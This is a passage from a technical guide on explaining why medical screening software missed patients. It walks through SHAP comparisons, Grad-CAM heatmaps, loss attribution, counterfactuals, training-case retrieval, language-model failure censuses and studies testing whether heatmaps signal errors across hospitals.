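Monitoring staff usually want to know why the software missed this patient when it found other people with tuberculosis. For that they need the last column of the table, which compares her with the average detected patient. She scored 3.5 lower, and the film accounts for 2.8 of that difference. Her own column explains why she scored 0.8 below the average person at the clinic, which staff rarely want to know. Her fever raised her score compared with everyone screened but lowered it slightly compared with the detected patients.

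The two comparisons can even differ on which inputs matter. Suppose a second missed patient has a film much like most people's, and it contributes only −0.1 to his score. The film hardly affected his score compared with everyone screened. But the detected patients' films contributed +1.2 on average, so his film lowered his score by 1.3 relative to theirs, which could be the whole reason for the miss.

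Staff can make the second comparison by subtracting averages, as in the table, or by running SHAP again with detected patients as the comparison group. Lundberg and colleagues' method allows this because it calculates contributions against one comparison patient at a time and then averages them. The two approaches give the same result if the software only adds up the effects of its inputs, but the results can differ somewhat when inputs interact, as the cough and the film do here.

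Comparing a missed patient with detected patients also has a weakness. Detected patients scored highly, so whatever the software relies on most will tend to stand out in nearly every miss. If it depends heavily on films, the explanation will usually attribute the miss to the film. A reviewer can learn more by comparing the patient only with detected patients who also had clean films. If their coughs contributed +2.5 on average, she knows how much a cough typically contributes when the software finds tuberculosis despite a clean film, and that this patient's cough contributed much less.

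On a hospital ward, the natural comparison may be with the same patient a few hours earlier. Hardt and colleagues explain a rise in risk by comparing a patient's latest results with those from the clinician's last visit. In one of their examples, a patient's temperature has risen from 98°F at the last visit to 102°F. A method that tests only small changes would give the temperature little weight, because a reading slightly above or below 102°F would barely change the predicted risk. However, the rise from 98°F crossed the threshold for fever, which may well have raised the risk. Hardt and colleagues explained only alerts that had gone off, but the same comparison could help explain why a patient's score stayed flat in the hours before a sudden decline.

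### Heatmaps for images

An attribution to single pixels would be of little use to a radiologist, so most explanations of image software colour whole regions. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, reviewed 14 studies and found that the most common approach for existing networks was Grad-CAM and its variants. Selvaraju and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed the method for neural networks that process an image through a series of layers. It works as follows:

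1. Choose a class, such as "cancer", and run the image through the network to get that class's score, *y*.
2. Take the last layer that still has a spatial layout. It consists of coarse grids called feature maps, and each one records how strongly a certain visual pattern is present in each part of the image.
3. For each cell of each feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how fast *y* would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
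4. Average the gradients across each feature map to get a weight for that map.
5. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results together, replace negative values with zero, and stretch the grid over the image as colours.

In symbols, if $A^k$ is feature map number *k* and *Z* is the number of cells in it, the weights and the heatmap are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heatmap} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

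The choice in step 1 matters for a miss because common Grad-CAM programs explain the highest-scoring class unless the user picks another. When the software has missed a cancer, that class is usually "no cancer". The map then shows the auditor which areas counted in favour of a healthy result, and she could mistake them for areas the software found suspicious.

Suppose a network has two feature maps. One responds to dense spots and has a weight of +0.5 for "cancer", while the other responds to normal tissue and has a weight of −0.8. At the site of a missed tumour, their values are 2.0 and 1.5. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 2.0 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.2, which step 5 replaces with zero, so the "cancer" map is blank at the tumour. If the score for "no cancer" is the negative of the score for "cancer", both weights change sign, the sum becomes +0.2, and the "no cancer" map colours the tumour. An auditor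 who sees that map might conclude that the software detected the tumour and disregarded it, when it actually counted the spot as mild evidence of health.

Drawing both maps is safer. Colour at the tumour on the "cancer" map suggests that the network detected some evidence there but that the rest of the image outweighed it. A blank is harder to interpret, because step 5 produces the same zero whether the network detected nothing at that spot or detected evidence both for and against cancer. Auditors should also ask for the raw values, because many programs rescale each map so that its strongest region is bright red, even if the evidence there is negligible.

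Selvaraju and colleagues find the evidence against a class in another way, by reversing the sign of the gradients. The resulting map highlights regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the chosen class. On a mammogram where the network missed a cancer, the reversed map for "cancer" would show the tissue that lowered the score. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a variant, Contrast-CAM, which explains why the network chose one class rather than another. For a missed case, it would address why the network chose "healthy" rather than "cancer", which is close to what an auditor wants to know.

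Grad-CAM maps can be too coarse to show small lesions. *Attri-Net* (2024) notes that the maps are only as fine as the layer they come from. If that layer divides a 16-centimetre-wide image into 16 columns, each cell is a centimetre across, and the map cannot single out a fleck of calcium smaller than a millimetre. Pesapane and colleagues list other difficulties with mammograms. Some signs of cancer are tissue distortions with no clear outline, and others become visible only when the reader compares the two breasts or compares the scan with an earlier one.

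Pesapane and colleagues describe research on software that predicts cancer years ahead. For cancers diagnosed within about a year, its heatmaps tended to focus on a small area, much as those of detection software do, but for cancers more than three years away they reflected general features of the breast. When such software gives a low score to a woman whose cancer appears three years later, a diffuse heatmap that does not centre on a tumour does not necessarily indicate a fault.

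All of these maps require access to the network's internal layers, so a hospital that has bought a closed product depends on the supplier to produce them.

### Attributing the error instead of the score

Staff can also use SHAP to divide the software's error among its inputs. The usual measure here is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the software gave to the actual outcome. The missed patient had tuberculosis and a predicted probability of 2.2%, so her loss is 3.8. A patient with tuberculosis and the clinic's average score would have a loss of about 3.0. A positive contribution now means that an input made the prediction worse.

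Staff learn almost nothing new from applying this method to one missed patient. Anything that lowered her score also raised her loss, so her film and age will appear harmful, and her cough and fever helpful. The method is more useful across many people, both healthy and ill. A clean film slightly reduces the loss for each healthy person who has one, and greatly increases it for each patient with tuberculosis who has one. If staff average the film's contribution to the loss over each month, they can see whether films are improving the software's predictions overall, and when that changed.

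Lundberg and colleagues introduced loss attribution as a way to monitor hospital models after deployment. They trained a model to predict how long procedures would take and simulated its deployment on past hospital data. Partway through, they swapped the codes of two operating rooms. The model's overall error did not visibly change, but a plot of the part attributed to one room's code showed a jump. The same kind of plot also revealed a temporary fault in the data on general anaesthesia that nobody had noticed.

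Screening is a harder setting because clinics do not know the outcome for most unflagged patients. *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model*, a page of SHAP's documentation, shows that the calculation needs the true label for each case, and that even its baseline depends on that label. If a clinic uses only the patients whose diagnosis it knows, most of whom the screening software flagged, the sample will include few misses, and an input that causes misses may look harmless. A weighted random sample of unflagged people, like the one in the Shanghai scoliosis study, would avoid this.

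### Finding what would have had to differ

To find out what would have led to a flag, staff have to change the inputs and run the software again, because an attribution doesn't show what would happen if an input changed. The film took 1.6 off the missed patient's score, and adding that back gives −2.2, still below the threshold of −2.0. But the film also weakened the effect of her cough. If the software scored her with other people's films in place of her own, her average score would be −1.7, which is high enough for a flag.

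Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, turned this into a systematic search for the smallest change to a few inputs that would have given a different score, with all the other inputs left as they were. If *x* is the patient's real record, *f* is the software's scoring function and *y′* is the score staff want to reach, the search looks for an altered record *x′* that minimises

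$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first part is large when the altered record's score is far from the target, and the second is large when the altered record is far from the real one. The search increases λ, the weight on hitting the target, until the score is close enough. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by that input's typical variation across patients and add the results. A change of 10 therefore counts for less in a measurement that varies widely than in one that hardly varies. This measure also favours solutions that change only a few inputs, which are easier to read.

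They tried it on a small neural network that predicted diabetes risk from eight inputs, searching for changes that would give each woman a score of about 0.5. One woman would reach that score with an insulin level of 154.3 two hours into a test. Another would need both a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5.

The search can propose impossible patients. When Wachter and colleagues applied an early version to law students, whose race the data recorded as 0 or 1, it produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed this by trying each permitted value separately. More seriously, the method treats inputs as independent, so it may change a patient's weight without changing the values that depend on it. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation, partly because counterfactuals are also meant to help people check their data for mistakes, and a mistake can affect one value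 alone. Such checks are useful in an audit. If the software would have flagged a patient with a temperature of 38.5°C and her record has 37.0°C, a reviewer knows which entry to compare with the nurse's notes.

*Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023) includes a counterfactual for an actual false negative. The model predicts whether patients are ready to leave intensive care, so a false negative here is a patient it wrongly judged unready, not one whose disease it missed. The test set of 2,806 patients included 107 false negatives (3.8%), all of whom had left hospital alive without returning to intensive care.

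Small and colleagues build the altered record in small steps rather than one jump, following a path through regions where there are many real patients, which makes each step more plausible. They keep the patient's sex fixed and limit changes in age and length of stay. For this patient, the path to a "ready" result mainly involved coming off mechanical ventilation, breathing more slowly and having spent less time in intensive care. The researchers suggest that this last change, though impossible because the time has already passed, could still prompt the useful thought that if this were day three, we would be calling this patient ready.

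They also write that the available data make it hard to see why the consultant judged the patient ready, since the patient was in respiratory failure, and that the counterfactual may prompt the clinician to reconsider. This is an odd lesson because the discharge succeeded. An auditor who knows the outcome has more reason to ask what information the consultant had that the model lacked. Small and colleagues acknowledge that their data lacked information on organ support and medication, which can affect vital signs. A counterfactual can only involve inputs the model already uses, so it cannot identify a missing one.

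### Looking up similar training cases

Another approach is to find the training cases that the software treats as most like the missed one. An image network computes a list of numbers for each image just before the final score, and a program can find the training images whose lists are closest to the missed patient's. If 19 of the 20 images closest to a missed mammogram came from women recorded as healthy, the low score is unsurprising. A radiologist can look at those 19 images to see what they share with the missed one, and may discover that some of the women had a tumour that nobody recorded. If even the closest lists differ greatly from the missed patient's, the training data contained little that resembled the missed case.

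Staff can understand the result without mathematics, but they need the training data, which the supplier usually holds and may be unable to share for privacy reasons. Small and colleagues add that clinicians must work out for themselves what the examples have in common. The shared feature may be irrelevant, such as the make of scanner.

Pesapane and colleagues describe networks that score a mammogram by how closely its parts match a set of learned examples, called prototypes. When such a network misses a cancer, staff can see which prototypes matched. An ordinary network does not compare a new image with its training images when scoring it, so any similar cases offered as an explanation are selected afterwards.

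### Language-model explanations and a census of causes

A language model can write an explanation of a miss in ordinary sentences. If the screening software is itself a language model, staff can ask it why it did not flag the patient. Otherwise they can ask a separate model to explain the miss from the patient's record, the score and the attributions. This takes minutes and needs no technical skill. But the model writes its explanation afterwards, and nothing ensures that it matches the calculation that produced the score. It makes more sense to treat the explanation as a hypothesis that someone still has to test.

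*Can Its Own Misses Teach an MLLM to Find Small Brain Metastases?* (Duan, Geng and colleagues, 2026) builds such tests into its method. Brain metastases are tumours that have spread to the brain from a cancer elsewhere. Duan and colleagues trained a small language model that accepts images to read brain scans slice by slice and mark each metastasis with a point. Their software merges nearby points into candidates, ranks them, and reports as many as it can while averaging one false alarm per scan. A tumour counts as missed if no reported candidate lies within 5 mm of it.

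The software then assigns each miss to one of four causes, by testing the following conditions in order and stopping at the first that holds:

1. Not seen: none of the slices that the model read passed through the tumour.
2. Rejected: the software had a candidate at the tumour but ranked it too low to report.
3. Inconsistent: the model produced no candidate there, but another copy did, trained in the same way from a different random start.
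4. Not recognized: the model read a slice that showed the tumour, and no copy produced a candidate for it.

Duan and colleagues call this a failure census. A second language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the results, wrote a likely explanation and a prediction, and changed the system accordingly. Under a fixed rule, the change stayed only if the system then did better on a separate set of scans. After 15 rounds, the researchers ran the census on test scans that neither model had used, which contained 396 tumours. The counts are averages over three trained copies, so they include fractions.

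| Cause | Misses before | Misses after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected | 0 | 2.3 |
| Inconsistent | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| Not recognized | 82.0 | 18.0 |
| Total | 100.3 | 25.0 |

On scans from another hospital, the number of missed tumours fell from 112.7 to 36.0 out of 314, again mostly because the model had fewer recognition failures.

What staff could do about a miss depends on its cause. A less strict cut-off might have caught a rejected tumour, while an unseen one calls for smaller gaps between slices. "Not recognized" is the category left when the other three conditions fail, and it still covers 72% of the misses at the end. It shows where in the process the software lost the tumour but doesn't explain why.

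The second model generated possible reasons for the misses. Before the third round, 94 of the 110 tumours missed on the development scans were in the "not recognized" group, and most of these were small. The model's proposed explanation was that the smallest were tiny compared with the patches into which the system divides an image. After it doubled the size of the images and retrained the system, the share of tumours found rose by about five percentage points. Enlarging the images again later made the results slightly worse.

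In round 12, the second model found that the census could give the wrong cause for a miss. Of 50 tumours missed under a looser limit on false alarms, 19 had a point within 5 mm. According to the model's explanation, the software was merging the points for a small tumour with those for a neighbouring one, which left the merged candidate too far from the small tumour to count. The census would then give the cause as "not recognized" or "inconsistent", although the detection model had marked the tumour. Halving the merging distance raised the share of tumours found by about three percentage points. When the researchers later undid the change, performance on the test scans fell by about as much.

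Seven of the 15 changes failed, which suggests that a well-written explanation can be wrong, though a correct explanation can also lead to a bad repair. To check whether the census helped, Duan and colleagues repeated the process with a second model that was given only overall scores. This second run took 15 rounds to reach a level that the original had reached in eight. The result is encouraging, but it compares single runs, and the explanations went to a machine that could retrain the system rather than to staff deciding how far to trust it.

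Few hospitals could run the full census on a product they have bought, because it requires retrained copies. They could still identify the unseen and rejected cases if they had the supplier's list of candidates and a record of which slices the software read. Similarly, for tabular data, before running SHAP on a missed sepsis case, it is worth checking whether the patient's blood results reached the software.

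### Matching the method to the question

Staff will often need more than one of these methods, and the choice depends on what they want to find out and what the supplier will give them.

| Question about the miss | Method | What staff need |
|---|---|---|
| Would a slightly lower threshold have caught it? | Margin | The score, the threshold and other people's scores |
| Which inputs put this patient below the average person? | SHAP or LIME, compared with everyone screened | The patient's record and the ability to score altered copies |
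| Why did the software find other patients but not this one? | SHAP, compared with detected patients | The same, plus records of confirmed, detected cases |
| Why did the score not rise as the patient got worse? | Attribution compared with the patient's earlier results | Time-stamped results and a model that updates its score |
| Which parts of the image counted for and against disease? | Grad-CAM, drawn for both classes | The network's internal layers |
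| Which inputs are making the software's errors worse? | Loss attribution, averaged over many cases | The true outcome for a representative set of cases |
| What would have led to a flag? | Counterfactual | Many runs of the software, and limits on what may change |
| Which past cases did the software treat as similar? | Retrieval of training cases | The training data and the network's internal numbers |
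| What might the reason be, in plain words? | Language-model explanation | The case data and a way to test the answer |
| At what stage did the software lose the case? | Four-cause census | Intermediate outputs and retrained copies |

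## Checking whether the explanation is true and whether it signals an error

Monitoring staff can test whether the explanation of a missed case is faithful by comparing it with what the software does when someone changes its inputs or internal workings. They can judge whether it is plausible by comparing it with an expert's opinion. They can also check whether explanations of wrong results look different from explanations of right ones, which requires many examples of both.

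*Cross-Attention Multimodal Fusion for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Nantogmah, Alhassan and Alhassan, 2025) reports a missed cancer that shows a plausible heatmap does not guarantee a correct classification. The software classifies breast lesions from a mammogram and five clinical features, such as the shape of a mass, and it classed this cancer as benign. Yet the heatmap centred on a dense region with indistinct margins and distorted tissue, which are typical signs of cancer. Nantogmah and colleagues conclude that the software can focus on the right region and still misclassify the lesion because of irrelevant features of the image.

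The heatmap does not establish that. Nantogmah and colleagues had cropped each mammogram to the lesion, so the heatmap could highlight little else. They do not say whether this map shows evidence for "malignant" or for "benign". The map also leaves out the clinical features, any of which could have lowered the score.

### Checking that the explanation describes the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of whether a heatmap is faithful to the network it explains. The first replaces the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones, working back layer by layer from the output and redrawing the heatmap at each stage. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot be explaining what the network learned. The second test compares heatmaps from networks trained on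 shuffled labels with those from networks trained on the true labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which produces finer outlines, failed, as did a combination of the two methods. Their maps hardly changed when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. If a hospital's supplier used such a method, the hospital would get a crisp picture of the breast regardless of what the software had learned.

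Staff can't do this check by eye. With a third method, integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still recognisable after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The sign matters most for a missed case because it shows whether a region counted for or against disease.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the answer. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network used them.

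A more demanding check is to turn the explanation into a prediction and try to prove it wrong. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, treat a heatmap as a measurement, and reserve the word "explanation" for a description that predicts the model's output. They tested one such description, of a program that scores the risk from colorectal cancer in images of tissue. They moved the program's field of view gradually across a slide, so that one feature at a time came into it, and watched the score. As the description predicted, the score rose when fat cells mingled with the tumour. The description also predicted that healthy glands and immune cells would lower the score, but in the examples they show, both raised it. (Elsewhere on the slides, areas with immune cells often did score low.)

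Schirris and colleagues then asked the language model GPT-4o to guess whether the program had given each of 132 image patches a high or low score, using only a description of the patch and an explanation of the program. With the detailed explanation, its guesses had an AUROC of 0.62. A crude explanation, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, did just as well, and a deliberately irrelevant one about cows and camels got 0.55. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, the detailed explanation reached 0.79 and the crude one 0.77. The extra detail hardly improved GPT-4o's guesses, though it may have made the explanation more convincing.

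Monitoring staff can test explanations of tabular data in the same way. One such test was swapping the tuberculosis patient's chest film for other people's. Staff could also check whether other patients with a bad cough and a clean film have surprisingly low scores.

### When explanations disagree

Staff who run two explanation methods on the same miss will often get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed about which inputs mattered most, their order, or whether they raised or lowered the score. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses showed that the respondent either chose between conflicting methods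 arbitrarily, such as by picking a favourite, or did not know how to choose.

Explanation methods also disagree on health data. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five inputs, depending on the model and the stage of disease. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports a rank correlation of at most 0.11 between methods, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

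Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two explanations is correct, because the methods rest on different assumptions. For example, the tuberculosis patient's fever either raised or lowered her score, depending on the comparison group. Before interpreting a disagreement, staff should check that both methods used the same comparison group and explained the same quantity (log-odds or probability). If the methods still disagree about an input, staff can change that input and see what happens to the score.

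Rare diseases make explanations less stable. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* compared models trained with different proportions of lung cancer cases. As the cases became rarer, the ten inputs that LIME ranked as most important differed more from those of a model trained on equal numbers of people with and without cancer. Screening data are at the difficult end of this range because cases are rare.

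Explanations can also differ between models that give the same answers. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, trained three kinds of network to detect cancer in lung CT scans. The outputs of any two networks had a correlation of about 0.99, but their LIME explanations had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.25. They conclude that the networks relied on different parts of the image. That is plausible, but LIME's results also vary from run to run, and the paper does not report by how much. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared explanations both within and between kinds of network, using networks that judge the authenticity of images. Grad-CAM maps agreed much less between different kinds than within one kind, so at least some of the difference is probably real.

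The heatmap for the missed mammogram was well placed even though the network's answer was wrong. The lung networks mostly gave right answers, but their heatmaps highlighted different places from one network to another. An explanation of a miss therefore applies only to the network that made it. If the supplier replaces that network, the new one may miss the same patient for a different reason.

Poudel and Veksler also report that whenever their networks were wrong, the highlighted regions were mostly outside the lungs. If this were generally true, staff could use a heatmap to spot an error before anyone knew the diagnosis. But they tested on about a tenth of 1,190 scans, and the networks were right on 94% to 99% of them, so the three networks made roughly a dozen errors in total.

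### A large test of heatmaps as error signals

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran a much larger test. They used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to train a convolutional network, the type Grad-CAM was designed for, and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. They then tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network checked every X-ray for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Each check counts as one decision, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

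Both networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the randomization test, because randomizing the final layer produced maps almost uncorrelated with the originals. They did less well on plausibility. For 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, hit the outlined area 88.8% of the time. In an earlier benchmark, cited in *Position* (2026), all seven heatmap methods also located findings significantly less well than radiologists.

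To use heatmaps as an error signal, Chapagai and colleagues needed a measure that works before anyone knows the diagnosis. They chose anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total attribution that falls in the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the chest region covers}}$$

If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, enrichment is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, which was about the typical value for the convolutional network's flags. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1. Dividing by the area accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. Enrichment is a lenient measure, since a map centred on the wrong lung can score as well as one centred on the tumour.

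The researchers stated three hypotheses in advance:

1. Maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Maps for false alarms would be less concentrated than maps for correct flags.
3. Adding enrichment to the network's own confidence would improve the detection of errors at new hospitals.

For individual findings, the convolutional network's maps became less concentrated for five of six at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and did not become clearly more concentrated for any. The transformer's maps became more concentrated for some findings and less concentrated for others. Staff who tracked enrichment might notice that something had changed at a new hospital, but they could not tell from this whether the results had become less reliable.

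To test the second hypothesis, they calculated the AUROC for detecting failures with enrichment and compared it with the AUROC for the margin, which is the distance from the threshold in either direction.

| Network and type of decision | Signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, flagged | Margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Convolutional, flagged | Enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
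| Transformer, flagged | Margin | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |
| Transformer, flagged | Enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Convolutional, not flagged | Margin | 0.830 | 0.697 | 0.842 |
| Convolutional, not flagged | Enrichment | 0.351 | 0.300 | 0.221 |
| Transformer, not flagged | Margin | 0.817 | 0.585 | 0.814 |
| Transformer, not flagged | Enrichment | 0.582 | 0.403 | 0.519 |

Among flagged findings, enrichment was almost no help in identifying false alarms except for the convolutional network in Hanoi, and even there the margin worked better. False alarms made up 56.6% of that network's flags in Hanoi. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

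The third hypothesis failed. The researchers built an error detector from the margin and from how much the output changed when they mirrored the X-ray. They fitted one version with enrichment and one without on half of the NIH test patients, then tested both on the other half and at the new hospitals. The largest improvement in AUROC from adding enrichment was 0.008, and the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. For the convolutional network's flags in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646.

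### Why the signal reversed between hospitals

The detector got worse in Hanoi because the relation between enrichment and error reversed. At NIH, among flags with similar margins, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the fitted formula gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often correct, so the negative weight moved the detector's scores in the wrong direction. Enrichment calculated from LIME and SHAP shifted in the same direction, so the change was not specific to Grad-CAM.

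Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from the mix of findings. When they looked at one finding at a time, the convolutional network's enrichment was close to chance at both sites, with a median AUROC of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Enlarged hearts are a possible example of how the mix mattered. Maps for this finding were among the most concentrated, and it made up about 3% of the network's flags at NIH but 15% in Hanoi. If those flags were right more often than the others in Hanoi, concentrated maps would go with correct flags there, even if concentration didn't help distinguish correct enlarged-heart flags from wrong ones.

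Differences in the labels may also have contributed. The NIH labels came from automated searches of radiology reports, which miss some findings, so some of the "false alarms" with well-placed maps were probably correct. In Hanoi, five radiologists agreed on each label.

A hospital could refit the detector on its own labelled cases. When the researchers did this in Hanoi, enrichment got a positive weight, but the gain for flagged findings was 0.009, too small to distinguish from zero.

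### Smaller studies with better results

Two smaller studies did find that explanations can help signal errors. Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, tested software that identifies malaria parasites in images of blood and tells two species apart. They made Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP maps for each cropped image and counted how many overlapped closely with the parasite. The software was right 73.8% of the time when none of the maps overlapped closely and 89.5% of the time when all three did. On images kept back for testing, adding this count to the software's confidence raised the AUROC for detecting failures from 0.812 to 0.836.

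However, Bitew and colleagues measured the overlap with a box that someone had already marked around the parasite. In live use there is no such box, and a person would have to find a missed parasite before drawing one around it. The accuracy figures also cover all 2,847 crops, including the 1,708 that the researchers used to train the software.

*XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (Ridwan, 2025) used a signal that needs no such marking. Ridwan ran a pneumonia detector 20 times on each child's X-ray, with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much the heatmap varied. The heatmap was highly uncertain in critical regions for 83% of false alarms and 12% of correct flags. Ridwan did not check whether the detector's own confidence would have separated the two groups just as well, and does not report how often the heatmap was this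 uncertain for missed cases. The largest set of images in the study contained only six missed cases, and Ridwan describes the typical miss as a faint shadow of poor quality.

### Why a missed case can have a bright map

In many convolutional networks, including the one that Chapagai and colleagues used, the map and the score come from the same numbers. The network averages each of its final feature maps over all the cells, a step called global average pooling. It then multiplies each average by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a fixed number, the bias. It makes no difference to the total if the weighting comes first and the averaging second, so

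$$\text{score} = b + \sum_k w_k\,\overline{A^k} = b + \text{mean of the map}, \qquad \text{map} = \sum_k w_k A^k,$$

where *b* is the bias, $w_k$ is the weight of feature map $A^k$, and the bar means an average over its cells. This map is what Grad-CAM draws for such a network, apart from a constant factor and the removal of negative values.

Suppose the map has four cells, the bias is −2, and the software flags anyone who scores above 0.

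| Patient | Cells of the map | Mean | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 | No |
| B | 9, 3, 0, 0 | 3 | +1 | Yes |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | No |
| D | 3, 1, 0, −4 | 0 | −2 | No |

Patient A has a tumour in the first cell, where the map is brightest. The mean is only 1, so the score is −1 and the software misses the tumour. Patient B's values are three times as high, and the software flags B. If the program rescales the maps, A and B have identical heatmaps and opposite results. Patient C has the same score as A but no bright spot. Patient D's heatmap looks just like A's because Grad-CAM removes the −4, which is the strongest evidence in the image.

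The averaging also makes small lesions easy to miss. The convolutional network's map had 100 cells, and the highest value on eight X-rays that Chapagai and colleagues checked was about 31. A single cell with that value adds only 0.31 to the score, so a small lesion can have the highest value on the map and barely affect the score.

The full map is faithful by construction, so it is not independent evidence about whether the score is right. Chapagai and colleagues point out that enrichment could still have been useful, because it depends on where the evidence lies, not how much there is. But a confident false alarm usually also comes from something in the chest. Enrichment was no better at detecting errors in the transformer, which has no such pooling layer, so the equation cannot fully explain the poor results.

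The equation does not hold exactly for the missed mammogram, because that software passed the averages through further layers and combined them with clinical features. But the heatmap could have been well placed for a similar reason, with the lesion providing some evidence of cancer but not enough to outweigh everything else.

### Heatmaps of missed findings

The convolutional network's enrichment had AUROCs well below 0.5 for unflagged findings, which means that higher enrichment was associated with missed findings rather than correct negatives. In Hanoi, a random missed finding had a more concentrated map than a random correct negative about 78% of the time. A reviewer who took a well-placed map as a sign that the result was right would have tended to trust the misses more than the correct negatives.

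Chapagai and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a near miss, where the image contains real evidence of disease in the right part of the body, but too little to reach the threshold. Staff can see this more directly from the margin, which had an AUROC of 0.830 at NIH and 0.842 in Hanoi, compared with 0.649 and 0.779 for enrichment read in reverse. At Stanford the two were about equal, at 0.697 and 0.700. The transformer's maps showed no consistent pattern.

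Enrichment added a little information that the margin did not capture. For the convolutional network's unflagged findings, it improved the AUROC of the detector fitted at NIH by at most 0.002. When the researchers refitted the detector at each hospital, enrichment raised the AUROC by 0.030 at Stanford and 0.024 in Hanoi for the convolutional network, and by 0.052 at Stanford for the transformer. A hospital would need many confirmed misses to refit the detector (the convolutional network had 595 at Stanford and 985 in Hanoi), and Chapagai and colleagues think those misses would be better used to adjust thresholds and confidence scores.

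Even with an AUROC of 0.842, reviewers have a great deal to read. In Hanoi, each missed finding had, on average, about 5,300 of the roughly 33,800 correct negatives closer to the threshold than it was.

The two models gave contradictory results on where the maps pointed, as opposed to how concentrated they were. At Stanford, the brightest point on the convolutional network's map was on the disease in 68.7% of the findings it flagged but only 54.1% of all the outlined findings, so it must have been off target more often for the findings the network missed. For the transformer, the figures were 15.1% of flagged findings and 36.8% of all outlined findings, so its maps pointed to the disease more often in the findings it missed.

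### Misses caused by a misplaced threshold

The worst misses in the study came from the detection threshold, a cause that no heatmap could show. The convolutional network detected 42.4% of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, or one case out of 121. Yet it still ranked Stanford patients fairly well, scoring a random patient with edema above a random patient without it about 83% of the time. The researchers had set the threshold using NIH patients, and it was much too high for the scores at Stanford. The transformer detected none of the 121 cases, although its ranking was also well above chance, at 76%.

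An auditor who asked for a heatmap of each miss would get 120 pictures, each showing which parts of one X-ray contributed to a low score. She might reasonably look for something unusual about the patients. If she instead compared their scores with other Stanford patients' scores, she would see that most of the missed patients ranked high for that hospital, and that a lower threshold would catch many of them but cause more false alarms.

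The convolutional network's sensitivity for enlarged hearts also fell, from 40.9% to 13.6%, while the transformer's sensitivity for atelectasis (partial lung collapse) rose from 49.5% to 70.0%. So a single correction for all findings would not have worked. Chapagai and colleagues recommend that hospitals adjust the thresholds on a sample of their own patients before using the software. The sample has to include people the software did not flag.

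## Working out what missed cases say about atypical patients

When the data and the threshold are both sound (the edema threshold at Stanford was not), something about the patient is more likely to explain the miss. Reviewers who call such a case atypical could mean several things, and each needs a different response.

### Four reasons for a miss

| Reason | What happened | Evidence for it | Sensible response |
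|---|---|---|---|
| Faint sign | The disease left little trace in the data | The sign measures weaker in missed cases than in detected ones, and experts who don't know the outcome see little | Use another test, or screen again sooner |
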